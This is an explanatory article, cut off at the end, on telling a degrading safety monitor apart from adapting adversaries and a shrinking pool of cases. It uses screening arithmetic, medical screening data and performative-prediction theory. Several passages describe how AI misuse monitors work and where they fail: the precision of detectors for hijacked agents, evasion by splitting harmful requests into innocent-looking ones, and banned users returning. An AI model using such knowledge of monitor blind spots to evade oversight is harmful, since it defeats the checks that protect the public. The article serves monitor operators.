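# Why a deployed safety monitor's hit rate falls: telling a failing monitor from adapting adversaries and a shrinking target population

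## What does a monitor's hit rate measure, and why can it not name its own cause?

A safety monitor is an automated classifier, together with any human review behind it, that screens accounts, requests or content for misuse or unsafe behaviour. Companies that sell access to AI models use monitors to catch users who want help with weapons or cyberattacks, and social media platforms use them to catch spam and fake accounts. Hospitals use similar prediction tools to warn staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. People then act on the output, as when a company closes an account or a nurse starts treatment early.

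A monitor's hit rate is the number of confirmed cases it finds per 1,000 accounts or items screened, and it is the figure most readily available to operators. If the hit rate falls by half over a year, the monitor may be missing cases it used to catch, the people it is meant to catch may have learned to avoid it, or it may have worked, leaving fewer of them to find. Operators can't tell from the hit rate alone which of these explanations apply, though each calls for a quite different response.

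### From screening to action

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for one of its models, describes the stages of a misuse monitor. A fast classifier scans the messages in every conversation and determines only whether the topic falls under biological and chemical risk or under cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about policy, identifies the response's threat category and blocks the response if that category is high-risk. For higher-risk uses, another set of classifiers reads GPT-6 Astra's activations (the numbers it computes as it writes) and pauses the output while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. Accounts that reach a set level of risk may then go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, withdraw certain capabilities,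 or suspend or ban it.

*Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a similar arrangement at Anthropic, where the classifiers are versions of Claude models, each used to detect a particular kind of harm. After a flag, the company can add instructions that steer the reply, stop the reply, warn the user, or close the account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also provides for throttling and suspension.

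Every monitor of this sort needs a threshold. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formally describes a monitor that assigns suspicion scores as a conversation proceeds and triggers an audit when a score is at or above the threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but flags more innocent users, so the choice depends on how many false alarms the operator can review.

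The last step of the chain, the action, makes hit rates hard to interpret because it changes the population that the monitor screens. If the operator bans an account in March, the monitor no longer screens it in April.

### The quantities and how they fit together

Besides the hit rate, four quantities describe a monitor at work:

- Prevalence is the true share of screened accounts or items that are cases, whether or not the monitor finds them.
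- Recall is the share of true cases that the monitor flags. Epidemiologists call it sensitivity.
- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent accounts or items that the monitor flags.
- Precision is the share of flags that prove to be true cases. Epidemiologists call it positive predictive value.

Simple identities connect them, with every rate written as a proportion:

hit rate = prevalence × recall

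flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

precision = hit rate ÷ flag rate

The first identity assumes that reviewers confirm every true case among the flags. If they confirm only nine in ten, the hit rate drops by a tenth even if the classifier hasn't changed. Since the monitor includes its reviewers, the drop counts here as lost recall.

Other fields use the term "hit rate" differently. Research on police searches uses it for the share of searches that turn up contraband, which is precision. Psychologists who study signal detection use it for recall. The three measures can respond differently to the same change. If half of the bad actors on a platform disappear, the hit rate as defined here halves, precision falls by less than half, and recall can stay the same.

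### Two worlds with the same hit rate

Suppose a monitor screens 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1% are cases, with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It finds 6,000 of the 10,000 cases and raises 4,950 false alarms among the 990,000 innocent accounts, so about 55% of its flags are right. Its hit rate would fall by half if prevalence halved and the monitor performed as well as before, or if prevalence stayed the same and recall dropped to 30%.

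| | Starting point | Prevalence halves | Recall halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in the population | 10,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Hits | 6,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| False alarms | 4,950 | 4,975 | 4,950 |
| Precision | 54.8% | 37.6% | 37.7% |
| Missed cases | 4,000 | 2,000 | 7,000 |

The operator sees the hits and the false alarms. Both worlds have 3,000 hits and a precision of about 38%. The only visible difference is 25 extra false alarms, because the 5,000 accounts that are no longer cases are now innocent accounts, and the monitor wrongly flags one innocent account in 200. Chance variation would hide that difference. If innocent accounts trigger the monitor independently, the number of false alarms varies from round to round with a standard deviation of about 70.

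In principle, an operator who knew the exact false-positive rate could use the number of false alarms to calculate the number of innocent accounts, and from that the prevalence. In practice, the rate can't be known precisely enough. A false-positive rate of 0.5025% instead of 0.5% is enough to make one scenario look like the other.

Other possibilities also fit the same 3,000 hits. There could be 3,000 cases and a perfect monitor, or 30,000 cases and a monitor that catches a tenth of them. The hit rate gives only the product of prevalence and recall, so it cannot determine either one alone.

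The two worlds differ in the number of missed cases, which are among the accounts the monitor did not flag. About 2 in every 1,000 unflagged accounts are cases in the first world, compared with about 7 in the second. An operator who labels only flagged accounts will never see this difference. A random audit, in which people carefully label a probability sample of all traffic, can reach the unflagged accounts, but its results then need to be corrected for labelling mistakes.

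A high volume of alerts doesn't mean a monitor is working well, either. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026), a review of AI in clinical practice, describes how researchers at a large academic centre tested the Epic Sepsis Model. Hundreds of US hospitals use this tool to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations but missed two-thirds of the patients who had sepsis.

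### Why precision falls when cases become rare

In the first world, precision dropped from 55% to 38% although nobody had changed the monitor. The number of true cases halved, but false alarms stayed about the same because they come from innocent accounts, whose number hardly changed. An operator who treats precision as a measure of quality will therefore rate the monitor lower because there are fewer cases to find.

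Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect on financial data, where an official calendar shows which detections were real. Their detector scans stock-index futures for sudden price moves of the kind that follow an economic announcement. They ran it on three sets of dates. Every date on the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar had a real announcement, and none of the detections was false. Of the first Fridays of the month, 82% had a real announcement, and 9% of detections were false. From the sixth to the sixteenth business day of each month, only about 10% of dates had a real announcement, and 82% of detections were false. An analyst who averaged the precision from the first two sets would have expected 95.5% precision on the third. The actual precision was 18.3%, and the identity above, using the correct prevalence, predicted 17.7%.

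Huang and colleagues conclude that recall and the false-positive rate carry over from one population to another and that precision does not. The claim about precision is secure, but the other claim calls for some caution, because their detector found 90% of the real events in the Federal Reserve set and only about two-thirds in the other two sets. Cases in a different population can be easier or harder to detect, which matters for a monitor whose own actions keep changing the population.

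Misuse monitors look for rare events, where the effect is much larger. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that read the record of an AI agent's actions to judge whether planted instructions have taken it over. One of their detectors, a logistic regression based on which tools the agent called and how it behaved, has a respectable score on the usual measure, AUROC. The probability that it scores a randomly chosen attacked session above a randomly chosen clean one is 0.879. At its working threshold, it has a recall of 77% and a false-positive rate of 19%. On a test set split evenly between attacks and clean sessions, those rates imply a precision (the share of flags that are right) of about 80%. The same detector's precision falls to 7.6% when attacks make up 2% of sessions, or 12.2 false alerts for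 every true one. When attacks make up 0.1% of sessions, its precision is 0.4%, or roughly 250 false alerts for every true one.

Abbasi and colleagues also tested a released monitor on the same sessions, and it did no better. This monitor is a prompt that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request. With an openly available model, its precision was 7.3% at a 2% attack rate.

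They also found that precision depends on what the clean sessions look like. With attacks at 2% of sessions, the logistic regression's precision was 11.7% against ordinary clean sessions and 3.9% against clean sessions built to look suspicious. So if a platform's legitimate users take up security research, its monitor's precision could fall even if neither the monitor nor the number of attackers changes.

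Benchmarks seldom show any of this. In the eleven evaluations of such detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. Pramod and colleagues address the problem by reporting recall at a false-positive rate below 10%, a measure that does not change with prevalence. This is a sound way to compare monitors, but a threshold at that limit would be far too loose for the million accounts above, because it would produce 99,000 false alarms while catching at most 10,000 true cases.

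### Three causes and two rivals

Three causes can lie behind a falling hit rate in which the monitor or its effects play a part.

Monitor degradation is a loss of recall that arises inside the monitoring system, in its inputs, software, threshold or reviewers. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, because activation patterns differ between models. Keeping the old classifier after the model changes would be a clear case of degradation, and so would giving reviewers more flags than they can read.

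Adaptation is a change in bad actors' behavior, made in response to the monitor, that makes them harder to find. For example, a user can split a harmful task into a series of requests that each look innocent, so that no single one trips a filter, a technique that Pramod and colleagues study. If users turn to this technique because the monitor catches plainer requests, recall falls even though there are as many bad actors as before and the software still runs as it did.

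Depletion is a fall in prevalence that occurs because the intervention removed or deterred bad actors. It does not necessarily make the world safer. A bad actor who gives up on one AI service and moves to another leaves the first service's population, which lowers its monitor's hit rate.

In the first identity, degradation and adaptation both lower recall, while depletion lowers prevalence. The investigation therefore starts with an estimate of either recall or prevalence. Comparing that estimate with the hit rate shows whether depletion can account for the fall, but it cannot separate degradation from adaptation, because the two may lower recall by the same amount. Telling them apart requires evidence about where the change began.

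The false-positive rate can sometimes help explain why recall fell. If somebody raised the threshold, both rates fall, but if adversaries found a trick that evades the classifier, the false-positive rate stays the same. This evidence is weak, because a shift in the innocent traffic also changes the false-positive rate.

The causes can also act together. If prevalence and recall each fall by about 29%, the hit rate halves, and the useful question is how much each contributed. Depletion alone can even lower recall, because a monitor catches the easiest cases first and the remaining ones are harder to find, even though nobody has changed their behaviour. On a chart, this selective removal looks just like adaptation.

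An investigator has to exclude two further explanations that have little to do with how well the monitor works. The first is a decline that would have happened anyway. Meta's *Content actioned*, the company's guide to its count of enforcement actions on Facebook and Instagram, gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. Once Meta detects the link, it removes all 10 million posts, and the count shoots up because the spammers chose a crude method that was easy to spot. When the attack ends, the count may collapse even if detection has improved. The second is a new defence elsewhere. If a company gets better at stopping fraudulent sign-ups, fewer bad accounts reach the monitor that screens established ones.

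The other rival explanation is a change in what is counted. Meta counts the removal of a Facebook post with four photos as five pieces of content, but the removal of an Instagram post as one, however many photos it holds. Its totals exclude content and accounts that it blocks at creation, which would raise the figures for spam and fake accounts, "likely by millions a day". They also exclude posts that disappear because Meta has disabled the account behind them. A platform that counts this way will report fewer hits if it moves its enforcement earlier, or from posts to accounts, even if it stops just as much.

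Meta's log of revisions, *Corrections and adjustments*, shows that such changes are common. A rise in removals of fake accounts between the first and second quarters of 2023 came from a new accounting period, which Meta adopted to match the longer time for appeals under EU law. Later that year, Meta stopped counting phishing as spam. For early 2020, it first reported 2.3 million actions against violent content on Instagram, omitting nearly a fifth of the corrected total of 2.8 million. In 2019, Meta found that a logging fault had distorted its published figures for three quarters, though enforcement ran on a separate system and was unaffected.

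### What a wrong diagnosis costs

The mistake medical researchers have described most fully is taking a tool's success for failure. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) discusses a tool that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians see the warning and give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure never drops. When somebody later compares predictions with outcomes, the tool appears to have overestimated the risk.

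This is worse than the banned-account case because the hit disappears before anyone can confirm it. A patient the tool correctly flagged is recorded as a false alarm, and even directly measured recall comes out too low.

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) ran simulations in which the model itself never changed. A rise of 16 percentage points in the probability of treatment was enough to distort observed recall by about 40% and observed precision by about 65%. They warn that people who trust such distorted figures may update or abandon a model that works, harming patients.

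In the million-account example, an operator who makes the same mistake will look for hits that do not exist. Once depletion has reduced the population to 5,000 cases, retraining cannot bring back 6,000 hits. Lowering the threshold would raise the count somewhat but would also cause many more false alarms. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026), a guide for hospital laboratories, sensibly recommends finding the root cause first and treating retraining as one option among several.

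Confusing degradation with adaptation wastes effort. Engineers can spend weeks looking for a software fault when users have changed tactics, and retraining on old labelled cases will do little against the new tactics. If the fault is a broken data feed, collecting fresh examples of evasion will not repair it. If the decline would have happened anyway, the operator may credit its bans with an effect they never had and base its next policy on that mistake.

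Steady performance figures don't prove that a model is working well. According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), a model can keep its accuracy while its use does harm, and if it becomes less able to separate high-risk from low-risk patients after deployment, that may be a sign that the deployment helped.

For a misuse monitor, though, the most dangerous error is probably to treat a fall caused by lost recall as good news. False alarms lead to complaints and appeals, but missed cases often produce nothing visible to the operator. An operator who mistakes the second world in the table for the first believes that 2,000 cases have slipped through when the number is 7,000, and so has no reason to look for the other 5,000.

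## How far should the hit rate fall when the monitor is working?

A monitor's hit rate usually falls after launch, even if the monitor works well and nobody changes their behaviour. The first round covers all the cases that have built up over time, while later rounds cover mostly cases that have arisen since the previous round. An operator therefore needs to know how large a fall to expect before treating one as a warning. Epidemiologists have worked this out for cancer screening, where the same people are tested again every year or every few years.

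Facebook's removals of terrorist content in 2018 show the effect on a platform. *Hard Questions* (Bickert and Fishman, 2018) reports that the company acted on 1.9 million pieces of content in the first quarter, 9.4 million in the second and 3 million in the third. Most of the second quarter's removals were old posts that Facebook had found with specialised tools, and only 800,000 old posts turned up in the third quarter. Removals of newly uploaded content were about 2.2 million in both quarters, so the fall in the total does not by itself show that detection collapsed. According to Facebook's *How Are We Doing at Enforcing Our Community Standards?* (2018), the second-quarter peak also reflected wider photo matching and the repair of a bug that had blocked some removals.

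### The screening-round model

The standard model needs four quantities:

- I is the rate at which new cases arise, per 1,000 people or accounts.
- M is the mean detectable period, the average time for which screening could find a case before it ends or comes to light by itself. Epidemiologists call it the mean sojourn time.
- S is the recall of each screen.
- r is the interval between screens.

Before screening begins, cases arise as fast as they end, so the stock stays constant at I·M. If two new cases arise each month and each lasts six months on average, there are twelve at any moment. The first round of screening finds a share S of the existing cases.

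That leaves (1 − S) of the stock. If cases end at a constant rate, a fraction exp(−r/M) of those left will still be there at the next screen. Meanwhile new cases have arisen, and I·M·(1 − exp(−r/M)) of them are still present. Added together, the two groups make a stock of I·M·(1 − S·exp(−r/M)), and the second round finds a share S of that. After enough rounds, each screen removes just as many cases as the interval adds, and the hit rate settles at a steady state:

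first round = I·M·S

second round = I·M·S × (1 − S·exp(−r/M))

steady state = I·M·S × (1 − exp(−r/M)) ÷ (1 − (1 − S)·exp(−r/M))

*How Well Can Screening Sensitivity and Sojourn Time Be Estimated?* (Hijazy and Zempléni, 2020) gives a more general version in which recall and the rate of new cases vary with age. It includes the same two groups of cases, those that every earlier screen missed and those that have arisen since the last screen.

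Duffy and Gabe (2005), in *What should the detection rates of cancers be in breast screening programmes?*, used this reasoning to set targets for mammography. They assumed a recall of 90% and a mean detectable period of 3.3 years at the first screen and 3.9 years at later ones, when the women are older. They concluded that a first screen should find about 3.0 times as many cancers as normally arise in a year. Later screens should find 0.9 times the annual number if held every year, 1.5 times if every two years and 2.0 times if every three. The formulas above give 2.97, 0.86, 1.50 and 1.98.

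That agreement confirms the arithmetic, but real detection rates are a harder test. For the UK programme, which screens every three years, Duffy and Gabe expected 6.9 cancers per 1,000 women at first screens and 4.8 at later ones. The programme found 5.4 and 4.7. The model was close for later screens but too high for first screens, although 5.4 is within the range they considered acceptable, 4.1 to 9.6. Many faults would go unnoticed within a range that wide. Duffy and Gabe attribute its width to uncertainty about how long cancers stay detectable in younger women.

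### A platform that sweeps every month

Suppose a platform has 10 cases per 1,000 accounts when it switches on a monitor. A case lasts six months on average, the monitor sweeps every account once a month, and its recall is 60%. The figures below are calculated from the model, not observed.

The first sweep finds 6.0 cases per 1,000 accounts, the second 2.95, the third 1.92 and the fourth 1.57. The hit rate eventually settles at 1.39, a fall of 77%, even though the monitor has no fault, adversaries have not adapted and new cases arise at the same rate.

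The next table compares this monitor with a weaker and a stronger one on the same platform.

| Hits per 1,000 accounts | Recall 30% | Recall 60% | Recall 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sweep | 3.00 | 6.00 | 9.00 |
| Second sweep | 2.24 | 2.95 | 2.14 |
| Third sweep | 1.79 | 1.92 | 1.56 |
| Fourth sweep | 1.52 | 1.57 | 1.51 |
| Steady state | 1.13 | 1.39 | 1.51 |
| Average number of cases still active at the steady state | 3.22 | 1.64 | 0.94 |

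A better monitor's hit rate falls more steeply at first. From the first sweep to the second, the hit rate drops by 25% at a recall of 30%, by 51% at 60% and by 76% at 90%. By the second sweep, the best monitor in the table has the lowest hit rate of the three, because it has already removed most of what there was to find. Ranking three vendors' products by their hit rates in the second month would therefore put them in the wrong order.

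At the steady state, the hit rate is a poor indicator of recall. New cases arise at a rate of 1.67 per 1,000 accounts per month, and no monitor can keep removing more cases than arise. A monitor that misses a case this month may catch it next month, so even the weakest in the table eventually catches 68% of all cases, compared with 91% for the strongest. Tripling recall raises the steady-state hit rate by only a third, but it cuts the number of cases active at any time by 71%.

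The settled hit rate also depends on sweep frequency. If the platform with 60% recall moved from monthly to weekly sweeps, its settled hit rate per sweep would fall by nearly three-quarters, from 1.39 to about 0.37 hits per 1,000 accounts screened, even though it would catch more cases each month and catch them sooner.

### What a loss of recall looks like

Suppose the monitor with 60% recall has reached its steady state, and a fault then cuts recall to 30%. In the first sweep after the fault, hits drop by half, from 1.39 to 0.70 per 1,000. Then they start to climb, because missed cases stay on the platform and leave more for the monitor to find the next month. Hits follow a different pattern when the number of new cases falls, as the second row shows.

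| Hits per 1,000 accounts | Before | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Steady state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall halves | 1.39 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 1.13 |
| New cases arise half as often | 1.39 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Halving the monitor's recall lowers its hit rate by only 19% in the long run, while the average number of active cases nearly doubles, from 1.64 to 3.22 per 1,000. An operator who saw the hit rate rebound might well conclude that the problem had gone away.

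After a sudden drop, a partial rebound in hits suggests that the monitor has lost recall, while a gradual decline to a new steady level suggests that fewer cases are arising. If half of the existing bad actors also left at once, hits would fall immediately to 0.70 and stay there.

This evidence has at least two weaknesses. The first is that recall can erode gradually, so that the hit rate drifts from 1.39 towards 1.13 over many months with no sharp drop to notice. The second is that on a small platform, a real change can be hard to tell from chance. With a million accounts, the climb from 0.70 to 0.87 is a rise from about 700 hits to 870, which is hard to miss. With 10,000 accounts, it is a rise from seven hits to nine, which could easily be chance.

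The third is more serious. In the model, the monitor has a fresh chance of catching each case at every sweep, but a monitor with a fixed blind spot, such as a language it can't process, misses the same accounts every time. In the extreme case, where 60% of cases are always detectable and 40% never are, hits start at 6.0 and drop at once to 0.92, where they stay. If half of the detectable cases then became permanently undetectable, hits would halve to 0.46 without any rebound. Adversaries who find a trick that always works would produce this pattern, which would look on the chart like a sudden departure of bad actors. A rebound is therefore good evidence of lost recall, but recall can also fall without one.

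### What happened in repeated screening

Between 2000 and 2004, health authorities in England tested two rounds of bowel cancer screening on people aged 50 to 69. Participants posted stool samples and were offered a colonoscopy if the samples contained traces of blood. *The UK colorectal cancer screening pilot* (Weller, Coleman and colleagues, 2007) compared the rounds in the same general practices. The first found 1.35 cancers per 1,000 people screened and the second 0.94, a fall of 30%. The test's estimated recall in the first round was 58–64%, and the typical gap between invitations was 28 months. With those figures, the model gives a 30% fall if cancers stay detectable for about three and a half years. This is only a rough match, because 16% of the people invited to the second round had not been invited to the first.

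The pilot also shows that a fall in precision can have more than one cause. Precision fell from 8.5% to 5.3%, which is more than the drop in cancers can account for. Depletion can explain that drop, but it should also have slightly lowered the share of people who tested positive. Instead, that share rose from 1.59% to 1.77%. In an earlier trial in Nottingham, it had fallen from 1.38% to 0.84%. Weller and colleagues called the higher rate a cause for some concern.

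Evidence from cervical screening suggests that a better test produces a steeper fall. Rebolj, Cuschieri and colleagues (2022), in *Extension of cervical screening intervals with primary human papillomavirus testing*, studied a pilot in which some English practices replaced cytology, the microscopic examination of cells, with a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer. Among women under 50, the HPV test found 17.67 severe precancers or cancers per 1,000 in the first round, and cytology found 11.65. In the second round, about three years later, the HPV test found 1.21 and cytology 4.52. The hit rate fell by 93% for the HPV test, which is more sensitive, and by 61% for cytology.

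The second round covered only women whose first test was negative, which makes both falls larger than they would be in a whole population. Laboratories also chose which practices would switch, so the groups may have differed from the start. But randomised trials support the ordering. *Past and future of prophylactic ablation of the cervical squamocolumnar junction*, a review of ways to prevent cervical cancer, reports that all four European trials with follow-up data found fewer lesions in the second round among women first screened for HPV.

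The Dutch bowel screening programme provided something close to an experiment on lost recall. It began in 2014 with a threshold of 15 micrograms of haemoglobin per gram of stool. So many people tested positive that hospitals could not perform all the colonoscopies, and halfway through the year the programme raised the threshold to 47. The second round, two years later, used the higher threshold for everyone. *The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program* (Kooyker, Toes‐Zoutendijk and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares people whose first test used the lower, more sensitive threshold with people whose first test used the higher one.

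The second round found cancers or advanced polyps in 10.4 per 1,000 people whose first test had used the more sensitive threshold, and in 15.0 per 1,000 whose first test had used the less sensitive one. Both groups had the same test in the second round, so the higher hit rate came from the group that had been screened less well two years earlier. Among people who attended both rounds or tested positive in the first, the more sensitive threshold had found 43.3 cases per 1,000 in the first round and the less sensitive one 31.5, a gap of 11.8. The second round closed only 4.8 of that gap, bringing the two-round totals to 52.6 and 45.6. As in the model, missed cases raised the next round's hit rate, but most of the shortfall remained after two years.

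### Comparing accounts by their screening history

If removals are lowering the hit rate, the model predicts that it should fall among accounts the monitor has already screened and stay high among accounts it is screening for the first time. An overall hit rate, which combines both groups, cannot show this difference.

The Dutch data fit this. People who ignored the first invitation but took part in the second round had 30.1 cases per 1,000, two to three times the rate among those who had already been screened.

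*Screen-Detected Breast Cancer Outcomes by Mammography Participation in Immediate Past Screening* (Mao, He and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap in Stockholm, where mammography screening has run for decades. It followed 192,200 women invited in 2015. Those who attended had 5.46 cancers detected per 1,000 screenings that year and 5.59 in the next round. Their hit rate was flat, as it should be in a programme near its steady state. Women who skipped the 2015 round but attended the next had 7.35 per 1,000.

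Mao and colleagues' findings suggest that women who missed their most recent screening round had more advanced tumours because the cancers had extra time to grow. Women who skip screening may also differ from those who attend, and the women in Stockholm who had missed a round before their diagnosis were more often unemployed and had lower incomes. But if such differences explained the advanced tumours, they should also have appeared in women who attended the most recent round but missed the one before it. Among women whose cancers were found by screening, that group did not have more advanced tumours, while those who missed the most recent round did.

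With Duffy and Gabe's figures for recall and the detectable period, the model predicts that missing one round in a two-yearly programme should raise the next round's hit rate by about 54%. In Stockholm the difference was only 31%, though the margin of error just includes 54%. Women who skip rounds may also have fewer cancers to begin with, which would shrink the gap.

For a platform, the comparison can confirm that removal is working and also reveal a fall in recall despite the rebound. When recall halves, the hit rate among accounts screened for the first time halves and stays there, because no earlier sweep has changed the number of cases among them. In the example above, it would fall from 6.0 to 3.0, while the settled rate among older accounts would recover to within 19% of its starting value.

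| What changed | Hit rate at first screens | Hit rate at later screens |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor cleared the backlog | Stays the same | Falls, then settles |
| Recall halved | Halves at once and stays there | Halves at once, then partly recovers |
| New cases arise half as often | Falls gradually by half | Falls gradually by half |

The comparison works only if the accounts screened for the first time are similar from month to month. A platform that has scanned every account since the account was created has no old, unscreened accounts left. It can instead use accounts that are first screened when the company extends the monitor to another product or country, but those users may misuse the service more or less than existing users do.

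Separating the two groups also helps because their mix can change. Suppose first screens find 6.0 cases per 1,000 and all other screens find 1.39. If a fifth of the screened accounts are new to the monitor, the overall hit rate is 2.31 per 1,000. If the platform's growth slows and the share of new accounts drops to a tenth, the overall rate falls 20%, to 1.85, even though the rate within each group hasn't changed.

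### When detection stays flat

The hit rate does not fall in every screening programme. *Randomised controlled trial of mammographic screening in women from age 40* (Moss, Thomas and colleagues, 2005) describes a British trial that invited women for a mammogram every year. The first screen found invasive cancer in 0.09% of women, and the next four rounds found it in 0.08% or 0.09%. The model, however, gives a fall of nearly half by the second round, using the trial's first-round recall of 74% and the 2.4 years that Duffy and Gabe cite as the detectable period for women in their forties.

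The most likely reason is that there was hardly any backlog of undetected cancers. The first screen found about 1.0 cancers per 1,000 women, including non-invasive ones. In the trial's unscreened control group, 1.3 per 1,000 were diagnosed each year. The first screen therefore found less than one year's worth of cancers, whereas Duffy and Gabe would expect three years' worth in older women. Moss and colleagues mention a concern that tumours grow faster at this age, which was one reason for screening every year. Faster-growing tumours cause symptoms sooner, so fewer build up undetected.

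Ageing can also offset a fall in detection, because breast cancer becomes more common during a woman's forties. In a Swedish trial that Moss and colleagues cite, detection among women who joined at 40 to 44 rose from 0.07% at the first screen to 0.18% at later ones. The British trial found only 31 invasive cancers in the first round and 33 in the second, so chance could have hidden a true fall of a third. That trial took two X-ray views at the first screen and usually one after that, and estimated recall dropped from 74% to 47%. The drop in recall should have lowered detection further, so it cannot explain why detection stayed flat.

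Even here, women who had ignored earlier invitations had a rate of 0.18% at their first screen, twice the rate of the others. That figure is based on only 14 cancers, and some of these women may have finally come because they had noticed a lump.

Some kinds of online abuse probably resemble fast-growing tumours. If spam accounts last three days on average and the monitor sweeps once a month, almost none will last from one sweep to the next, so the model predicts a flat hit rate from the first sweep onwards. An early fall there can't come from clearing a backlog and needs another explanation.

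### What happens to precision

It is hard to tell from screening programmes how precision changes as cases become rarer, because the first round removes the cases that are easiest to detect, which changes the mix of cases as well as their number. HPV vaccination gives clearer evidence because it makes cervical disease rarer while laboratories keep using the same test.

Teoh, Nam and colleagues (2022), in *Test Performance of Cervical Cytology Among Adults*, examined the records of 46,988 American patients aged 21 to 35. Among patients with abnormal cytology, 17.4% of the vaccinated had a serious lesion, compared with 21.3% of the unvaccinated. This percentage, the test's precision, was lowest, at 11.9%, in those vaccinated before the age of 21, whom the vaccine protects best. In those vaccinated later it was 30.7%, higher than in unvaccinated patients. Precision rose and fell with the prevalence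 of serious lesions, which among fully vaccinated patients was 1.4% in the early group and 3.0% in the late group.

Lei, Ploner and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of HPV vaccination on cervical screening performance*, compared 153,250 Swedish women at their first screening. The study has the advantage that all the women were 23. Cytology led to the discovery of serious lesions in 38 per 1,000 unvaccinated women, 23 per 1,000 of those vaccinated at 17 to 22, and 15 per 1,000 of those vaccinated before 17. The precision of a high-grade result, the more severe of the two kinds of abnormal result, was 69.9%, 64.9% and 57.4% in the same groups.

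Precision fell less than the simple identity predicts. Among unvaccinated women, high-grade results included 14.7 true cases and 6.3 false alarms per 1,000 women screened. In the group vaccinated before 17, true cases dropped to 5.4 and false alarms to 4.0. If false alarms had stayed at 6.3, precision would have been 46%. The vaccine presumably also prevented minor infections that can look like serious disease under a microscope. Something similar could happen on a platform if the users who leave include borderline ones who used to set off false alarms. An operator who assumes a constant false-positive rate would then expect too large a fall in precision.

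Precision can rise after the first round of screening. The *NHS Breast screening programme screening standards* for England require that at least 8% of women referred for further tests after a first mammogram prove to have cancer, and at least 24% of those referred after a later one. The standards also allow services to refer up to 9% of women after a first mammogram but only 4% after later ones. Mammogram readers can probably dismiss more harmless features when they have an earlier image for comparison, though the two groups of women also differ in age. A monitor that stores the results of earlier reviews could likewise stop flagging accounts that reviewers have cleared, so its precision could rise while the number of real cases falls.

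### Where platforms depart from the model

Banned users can return under another name. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that in June 2025 the company had banned an account belonging to the perpetrator of the Tumbler Ridge attack. OpenAI discovered a second account after the police released the person's name. The company's system for recognising returning banned users had not caught it.

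If half of the users removed from the imaginary platform came back under new accounts within a month, the hit rate would settle at about 2.4 per 1,000 instead of 1.39, and the operator would be catching many of the same people repeatedly. Returning users also distort the comparison by screening history, because they raise the hit rate among new accounts and lower it among old ones. A monitor that is clearing its backlog produces the same pattern, but returning users can produce it even if nobody has left. The comparison is more reliable when the operator can link accounts by payment details, devices or other traces, and so count returning users as already screened.

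The model also treats all cases as equally durable. Duffy and Gabe warn that a population may include both slow and fast cancers, in which case the first round finds more of the slow ones. Platforms surely have both throwaway accounts that last hours and accounts that people misuse for years. The first sweep will remove many of the long-lived accounts, so the cases in later sweeps will be shorter-lived on average. A single value of M estimated from the first two sweeps will then predict later sweeps badly.

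The model also holds the arrival rate of new cases constant, which is reasonable for breast cancer over a few years but much less so for online abuse. A spam campaign or a new AI model with more dangerous abilities can change the rate within days. News of bans can also lower it by deterring people from trying.

Even if all the assumptions held, an operator could not determine the monitor's recall just by fitting the model to a falling hit rate. If the hit rate halves from the first sweep to the second, the recall could be 60% with a detectable period of six months, or 80% with a period of 2.2 months. More sweeps would distinguish the two, since the hit rate would settle at 1.39 for one pair of values and about 2.5 for the other, but only if new cases kept arising at the same rate throughout.

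Hijazy and Zempléni had this problem with far better data than most platforms have. They simulated a breast screening programme with 10,000 women at each year of age, so they knew the true values, and then tried to estimate those values from the screening results. Their estimates of recall and of the detectable period had a correlation of −0.83. When screens were two years apart, a short detectable period with high recall fitted the data about as well as a long detectable period with low recall. The estimates also depended on the assumed shape of the distribution of detectable periods, which nobody can observe directly in real patients.

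The simulated data even included interval cases, which are cancers found by another route after a screen that found nothing. An operator who has only a series of hit rates has less information, and can best use the model to calculate a range of expected falls from several plausible values of recall and the detectable period. A fall well outside that range warrants investigation, but a fall inside it does not rule out a loss of recall.

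## What does the theory of performative prediction say about the three causes?

The screening model assumes that nobody responds to being screened. That is reasonable for tumours, which don't change when a laboratory raises its threshold, but a spammer who loses an account may change tactics or give up. In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt published a theory of such responses, which they named performative prediction. It covers any predictive model whose deployment changes the data it later receives. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) review the field in *Performative Prediction*. The theory's definitions let an operator separate how much of a fall in the hit rate is due to the monitor from how much is due to the people it screens. The theory also explains how a monitor's records can look good while it misses more and more.

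### The distribution map

Textbook machine learning assumes a fixed source of data, such as a stream of emails that stays the same whichever spam filter a company installs. Performative prediction replaces this assumption with a distribution map, which gives the mix of data D(θ) that would follow if a company deployed model θ. For a safety monitor, θ should include the threshold, the reviewers and the penalties as well as the classifier, because a ban and a warning affect later traffic differently even when the same classifier triggers both.

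A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that follow its own deployment:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over examples z from D(θ)

The loss ℓ is the penalty the operator chooses for each error. For example, a platform might count one point for every case it misses.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that follow its own deployment. Retraining on those data then gives the same model again. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all, which means comparing each model on the data that would follow that model:

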